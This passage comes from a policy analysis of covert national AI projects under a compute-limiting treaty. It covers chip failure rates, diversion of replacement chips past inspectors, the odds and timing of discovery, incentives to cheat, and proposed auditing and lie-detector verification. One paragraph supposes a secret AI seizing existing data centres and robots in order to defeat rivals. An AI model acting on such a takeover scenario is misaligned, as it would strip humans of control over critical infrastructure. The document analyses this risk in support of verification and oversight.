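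However, the five-year figure is the commenter's impression, and the result depends heavily on the failure rate. If only 5 percent of the chips failed each year, 900,000 would still work after ten years. Operators could also run the chips less hard or keep some as spares.

If the chips last five years on average, the state would have to replace about 300,000 a year to keep all 1.5 million running. It would have to divert these replacements from factories that inspectors were watching, and each diversion could expose the project.

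Spies might find a covert project sooner. The same sceptic put the chance that they would at more than 70 percent, and expected the other side to bomb the project. The sceptic also thought a secret AI would need to build robots, chips and weapons before it could defeat anyone, and outsiders would notice. On this view, Plan A is more vulnerable to a secret AI than a world without advanced fabs, because the AI could seize existing data centres and robots instead of building its own.

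The sceptic argued that neither government would try to cheat if both were frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal. Another participant answered that each could still gain an advantage by building an AI slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed. Greater fear, this participant said, would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but they would have the same reason to break it. The sceptic replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

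A 70 percent chance of discovery deters a government less if the discovery is likely to come late. If the chance is 70 percent over ten years and the same each year, it is about 11 percent in any one year and only 30 percent within the first three. A government that needed its hidden chips for just three years might accept that risk. The threat of bombing would also be less convincing if the evidence were ambiguous, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and neither could attack the other's data centres without risking a much larger war.

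The AI Futures Project wants to speed up two technologies that might find a covert project earlier. AI auditing would let a machine search confidential records without showing them to the other side, and inspectors could use a reliable lie detector when they interview chip engineers and officials. It acknowledges that lie detectors have drawbacks, and wants developers to work on them openly so that no company or government can control the technology.
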